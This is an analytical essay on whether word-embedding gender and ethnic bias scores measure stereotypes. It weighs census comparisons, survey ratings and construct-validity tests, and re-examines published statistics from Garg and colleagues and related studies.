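The match with workforce data shows that the scores contain some information about which jobs women held. It does not by itself show that the scores measure stereotypes, which are beliefs about people. Those beliefs are related to workforce shares, because people partly learn what to expect of nurses from the nurses they meet, but they can exaggerate the actual shares or lag behind changes in them.

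A score that perfectly matched the share of women in every job and decade would only reproduce census figures. To be useful as a record of stereotypes, the scores have to differ from the census somewhere. But researchers can then present either result as a success, by taking agreement as evidence that the method is accurate and disagreement as evidence that it has found a stereotype.

Garg and colleagues validate the scores against women's share of each job, which they call "an objective metric of social changes", and later attribute part of the remaining disagreement to stereotypes not reflected in the census data. Durrheim and colleagues treat the same workforce figures as an index of real-world discrimination.

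Each reading is reasonable, but a comparison with the census cannot support all of them. One can write a job's score as

score = a + b × percentage difference + stereotype beyond the workforce + everything else

where "everything else" includes second meanings, noise and drift. The census comparison estimates a and b but cannot separate the last two terms. The use of "secretary" for cabinet members probably explains why that job scores further towards men than its workforce predicts. For most jobs no such explanation comes to mind, so it is tempting to read the whole gap as belief.

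The word "stereotype" can also mean either a belief about numbers, such as "most nurses are women", or a belief about what a group is like, such as "nursing suits women". Someone can hold the first kind of belief without the second, and surveys often ask only about numbers. In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) asked Americans to place kinds of people, such as doctors and bullies, on a scale from "always male" to "always female". They also asked what percentage of each kind were Black, White or Asian. Answers like these are guesses about real shares, so they should follow the real shares wherever people know them.

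### What would count against the scores

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe seven kinds of evidence for it and stress that validity is always a matter of degree. Three of these kinds of evidence matter most for the census comparisons.

Convergent validity means that a score agrees with other sound measures of the same thing. Discriminant validity means that it does not correlate with something else more strongly than it should. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of using income to measure socioeconomic status. If the results correlated perfectly with gender, something would be wrong, because gender and status are only somewhat related. Predictive validity means that a score predicts other facts that should be related to the thing measured and were not used to compute the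 score.

| Kind of validity | What would support the scores | What would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent | They agree with surveys of stereotypes from the same period | They disagree with those surveys about which jobs or traits people linked with women |
| Discriminant | They follow stereotypes more closely than they follow workforce shares or word frequency | They follow one of these as closely as stereotypes, or more closely |
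| Predictive | They predict related facts, such as who works in a job | They predict nothing, or nothing that simpler figures don't predict as well |

By these definitions, the census match is evidence of predictive validity. It would be evidence of convergent validity only if the workforce share were itself a measure of stereotypes. A very close match would be a bad sign for discriminant validity.

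*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes a test of discriminant validity called construct-based differential prediction. In this test, a depression questionnaire should predict the outcomes of depression better than those of anxiety, and it fails if it predicts both equally well. There is no agreed rule for how large the difference has to be. For bias scores, the equivalent test is whether they follow stereotypes more closely than they follow workforce data.

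### Ratings of 44 occupations

Garg and colleagues had data for such a test. Bolukbasi and colleagues had earlier paid people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate how strongly occupations are stereotypically linked with men or women. For 44 of these occupations, Garg and colleagues also had census figures and scores from the Google News embedding.

| Used to predict the scores | r² |
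|---|---|
| Percentage difference in the workforce | 0.452 |
| Stereotype ratings | 0.655 |
| Both | 0.669 |

The stereotype ratings predict the scores better than the workforce figures do. Once the ratings are included, the workforce figures add no statistically significant predictive power (p = 0.203). Garg and colleagues conclude that the scores are closer to human stereotypes than to actual participation in the jobs. I think this is the best evidence in their paper that the scores measure stereotypes, because the workforce figures could easily have been the better predictor.

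The result is less certain than the table suggests. The scores correlate at 0.81 with the ratings and 0.67 with the workforce shares. In a standard test for comparing two correlations from the same jobs, the difference is right at the usual significance threshold (p ≈ 0.05). With the ratings held constant, the workforce shares still correlate with the scores at 0.20 (95 per cent interval from about −0.11 to 0.47), so they may still matter somewhat. The ratings and workforce shares correlate at 0.73, so 44 jobs are too few to separate them well.

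Garg and colleagues then looked at what the workforce leaves unexplained. They predicted the scores from the workforce, predicted the ratings from the workforce, and correlated the two sets of residuals. They report a correlation of 0.811, but their own regression tables imply a lower figure. The correlation between such residuals is a partial correlation, which one can calculate from the t-value of the ratings in the joint regression:

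partial r = t / √(t² + degrees of freedom) = 5.179 / √(5.179² + 41) ≈ 0.63

The published 0.811 is almost identical to the plain correlation between scores and ratings (√0.655 ≈ 0.81), so the calculation may have left out the adjustment for the workforce. With the lower figure, the ratings explain about 40 per cent of the variation that the workforce data leave unexplained, instead of 66 per cent, but the relation is still clear (p < 0.00001). At least some of the gap between the Google News scores and the census therefore seems to reflect stereotypes rather than noise.

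The ratings may also do better because raters and embeddings both deal with a word, whereas the census deals with a category of workers. A rater who reads "painter" may think of an artist, as many writers do, while the census category may consist mostly of people who paint houses. The ratings would then fit the scores better for a reason that has little to do with beliefs about gender. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) repeats a general warning that a comparison measure may share the limitations of the measure under test.

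The ratings and the news text are also both modern. Garg and colleagues infer that embeddings can measure stereotypes in periods when nobody collected ratings. This assumes that the COHA embeddings behave like the Google News embedding. The COHA embeddings fit the workforce data much less well, so they may fit stereotypes less well too.

### Surveys from the time

Two sets of older surveys allow a more direct check of the COHA embeddings, although both concern personality traits rather than jobs. Garg and colleagues compared survey ratings of adjectives as masculine or feminine, collected in 1977 and 1990, with scores from the 1970s and 1990s embeddings. They used 230 of the 300 adjectives because the other 70 were too rare.

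The table sets these results beside the fits for jobs in the same embeddings.

| Embedding | r² with ratings of adjectives | r² with workforce, for jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s, word2vec | 0.062 | 0.183 |
| 1990s, word2vec | 0.095 | 0.123 |
| 1970s, SVD | 0.127 | 0.370 |
| 1990s, SVD | 0.116 | 0.284 |

The paper's main text gives 0.095 as the lowest word2vec value, but the regression table for the 1970s gives 0.062, which is consistent with the table's t-value. All four relations with the ratings are weak, though highly significant because there are so many adjectives. Knowing how feminine people found an adjective reduces the typical error in predicting its score by only 3 to 7 per cent. The list even includes "masculine", "feminine" and "effeminate", for which agreement should be easy. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the scores capture these stereotypes "noisily".

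In all four embeddings, the scores fit the workforce data better than they fit the surveyed stereotypes, which is the opposite of the result for the 44 occupations. This comparison isn't a fair test of discriminant validity, because the two columns use different words and trait ratings may be harder to match. But the only historical evidence on gender stereotypes is weaker than the census evidence it is meant to support.

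Another useful check would be to compare the 1990 ratings with the 1970s embedding. If they fit it as well as they fit the 1990s embedding, the scores would reflect lasting connotations of the adjectives rather than the attitudes of a particular decade. Garg and colleagues do not report this comparison.

The other surveys asked Princeton undergraduates which traits they considered typical of ten ethnic groups. A trait's score is the percentage of students who chose it. Garg and colleagues compared the answers about Chinese people from 1933, 1951 and 1969 with embedding bias scores based on 17 Chinese surnames. Pooling the three surveys gave 35 data points and an r-squared of 0.146 (p = 0.023).

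These points come from only 15 adjectives, most measured more than once. If an adjective's deviations from the fitted line have a correlation of 0.5 between decades, the t-value could fall from 2.4 to as low as 1.8, which would no longer be significant.

For 12 adjectives with figures from both 1933 and 1969, Garg and colleagues compared the change in the percentage of students who chose each adjective with the change in its score. The r-squared was 0.472 (p = 0.014). A shift common to all words cannot produce this correlation. This is also the only check in the paper that compares changes in the scores with changes in what people said they believed.

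The correlation of 0.69 is based on only 12 words, so its 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 0.19 to 0.90. The students' answers could therefore account for between 3 and 82 per cent of the variation in the changes. The words are also not fully independent, because "deceitful" and "sly" are near-synonyms, as are "quiet" and "reserved".

The residuals have a skewness of 1.9, where 0 means symmetrical, and a test rejects a normal distribution (p = 0.001). With 12 points, skewness cannot go much above 3, which would require 11 identical residuals and one outlier, so 1.9 suggests that one or two adjectives moved much further towards Chinese surnames than the line predicts. The p-value and interval for the relation assume roughly normal residuals, so neither is reliable here. Refitting the line 12 times, leaving out a different adjective each time, would show whether a single word produces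 the relation or hides a stronger one.

### From jobs to adjectives

Most of the evidence for the scores is about jobs, but many of the historical conclusions are about adjectives. Garg and colleagues admit that they cannot directly validate those conclusions and rely on the earlier checks instead.

Their main example is the women's movement. They correlated the adjectives' gender scores in each decade with those in every other decade, then looked for neighbouring decades between which these correlations change unusually sharply. The change from the 1960s to the 1970s stood out, and they link it to the movement. Their appendix repeats the test with SVD embeddings and with jobs in place of adjectives.

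| Words | Method | Most distinctive change | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | word2vec | 1960s to 1970s | 0.00007 |
| Adjectives | SVD | 1970s to 1980s | 0.00004 |
| Jobs | word2vec | 1980s to 1990s | 0.0002 |
| Jobs | SVD | 1970s to 1980s | 0.000005 |

The sharpest break falls between the 1960s and the 1970s only in the version in the main text. With SVD, six of the eight changes between neighbouring decades are significant for adjectives, including the one from the 1910s to the 1920s. A social movement could affect books ten or twenty years later, so these results are compatible with the historical account, but they would fit several other accounts almost as well. The scores' agreement with workforce data does not help to choose between these accounts.

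### From averages to single words

An average over 70 jobs can be informative even if many of the individual scores are wrong. The reverse step, from a valid average to the score of one word, is much riskier. The lists of top words in the appendix contain some odd results:

- "Dentist" is among the ten jobs closest to women's words in seven of the nine decades, although nearly all American dentists were men for most of the century.
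- "Sailor" is among the top ten for women in the 1940s, 1950s and 1970s.
- "Masculine" is the third most female adjective in the 1980s.

These results make more sense given that an embedding records which words appear in similar contexts, not who holds a job. Dentists may appear in stories mainly when a mother takes a child to an appointment, and "masculine" is common in writing about gender, much of which is about women. Both words really are associated with women in the text, but that doesn't show that the writers believed dentists are women or women are masculine.

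Garg and colleagues warn against dwelling on the rankings of individual words, but they do discuss "hysterical". It was among the five most female adjectives in the 1920s and outside the top hundred in the 1990s, which they take as a sign that the word had become more general. In the Google News embedding, however, it ranks in the top ten. Either the word regained its old association within a few years, or it is used differently in the two collections of text, or one of the scores is noise.

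### From text to public attitudes

Mirzaev and colleagues suggest that bias scores describe a particular embedding instead of directly describing its text. They found that the number of entries per vector often affected the average size of the bias more than the choice of text did. In one case, it changed which collection of text appeared more biased. This matters less for comparisons between the COHA decades, which share the same settings.

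Inferring from text what the public believes is a larger step. Joseph and Morgan studied this step for present-day Americans, using the survey described above. In the survey, 247 online respondents rated 57 kinds of people on 17 dimensions, including gender, age, race, strength and links to institutions such as medicine. Joseph and Morgan compared these ratings with scores from publicly available embeddings.

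On average the scores matched the survey closely, but they matched much better for gender than for race. The choice of dimension affected the match more than the choice of embedding or formula did, so a good result for gender is little evidence that the same method works for ethnicity. Joseph and Morgan also found that the scores were most accurate for extreme, widely shared beliefs, and that one could be highly confident only in the scores for those beliefs. This limits their use in history, because those are the beliefs historians are most likely to know about already.

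Some papers have made the existing evidence look weaker than it is by reporting r-squared values as correlations. Joseph and Morgan describe Garg and colleagues as finding correlations of 0.65 with surveyed beliefs about gender and 0.15 for ethnicity, but the correlations are about 0.81 and 0.38. Durrheim and colleagues make the same mistake with the workforce comparison, giving r as 0.50 when it is 0.71.

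The historical case is harder because the writers were not a sample of the public. In the Kenyan newspaper, the scores became more favourable to women leaders while surveyed attitudes became less favourable. This shows that a close match with an outside statistic cannot rule out a difference between a text and its readers' attitudes, though it does not show that every newspaper or book differs in this way.

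It is also unclear whether language shapes people's associations or reflects what they already believe. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* points out that this makes it hard to tell whether biased language causes implicit bias. Its studies try to avoid the problem by using words such as "cause", which people rate as neutral even though it mostly appears beside words for bad things. Such words also show that a word's associations in text can differ from what people consciously think of it.

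To find out how texts affect readers, researchers have to study readers. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), which proposes a measure of how much search results reinforce gender stereotypes, acknowledges that its predictive validity cannot be properly discussed without a user study. Researchers can no longer run such a study on people who were reading in 1910, though diaries, letters or old opinion polls might provide some of the missing evidence.

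### From scores to harm

Researchers have also used bias scores to judge whether software built on embeddings will treat people unfairly. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested this use in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020). They weakened or strengthened the bias in many embeddings, measured the bias in each with WEAT, and built language systems from them.

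Across hundreds of models in English and Spanish, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable correlation between WEAT and the bias of the finished systems, which either worked out whom a pronoun refers to or detected hate speech. A pronoun system was biased if it did better when "he" referred to a physician than when "she" did. A hate speech detector was biased if it worked better for messages aimed at one group than at another. Even the direction of the bias could depend on how the embeddings were trained. With unmodified embeddings trained on the same English tweets, one training method made the detector 10 percentage points more precise for hate speech aimed at men than at women, and the other made it 4 points less precise.

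Katô and Miyao (2024, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*) suspected that the earlier study had compared measures of different biases. The WEAT word lists in that study covered careers and family, or science and the arts, while the pronoun test covered specific jobs. Katô and Miyao repeated the comparison with 45 embeddings, using the job words from the pronoun test.

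| System | Words used for WEAT | Correlation with the system's bias |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, gender | Original WEAT lists | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Pronouns, gender | Words from the test | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | Words from the test data | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | Words from the test data | −0.23 to 0.24 |

The scores can predict a system's behaviour very well when the scores and the task concern the same words and the task depends directly on associations between them. For hate speech, using the same words hardly improved the predictions. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a hateful word doesn't always make a message hateful, so the task depends on more than the vectors of single words.

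The high correlations also have limits. Katô and Miyao changed the bias of their embeddings by moving the job words and their near neighbours. Their result shows that moving these words changes the system, but not that ordinary differences between embeddings would predict its bias as well. Some systems remained biased even when WEAT was zero, with an accuracy gap of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pronoun test, although it is a test of harm, does not separate stereotypes from workforce shares, because it takes its stereotypes from US labour statistics. A "stereotypically female" job in the test is one that mostly women hold.

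This counts little against the historical scores, because an embedding of 1920s text is unlikely to be used in a hiring tool. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still consider measures like WEAT good for describing bias in human texts, but they did not test that use, so their paper is not evidence for it.

### The case for a positive control

The best defence of the census comparison is Garg and colleagues' modest claim that it is a positive control, though they concede that even this control may be limited. If "nurse" and "engineer" had the same gender score in every decade, we would have little reason to trust the embeddings on anything subtler.

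Defenders can add that no ideal benchmark exists. If researchers had a full survey of stereotypes for every decade, they would hardly need the embeddings. Without one, they have to combine imperfect checks. The census, the crowdsourced ratings and the old surveys all agree with the scores to some degree, and because their weaknesses differ, they are stronger evidence together than any one of them is alone. Durrheim and colleagues rely on this kind of combined evidence when they describe embeddings as valid and reliable.

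I find this defence convincing as far as it goes, but it doesn't support everything the papers claim. Elsewhere, Garg and colleagues write that their checks "validate that embeddings capture historical attitudes", including changes in them. A positive control can't establish that, because a laboratory test that reacts to every sample would also pass it. Laboratories therefore also use negative controls, which are samples known not to contain the substance they are looking for. Placebo words and statistics would serve as negative controls for bias scores, but the census comparison includes none.
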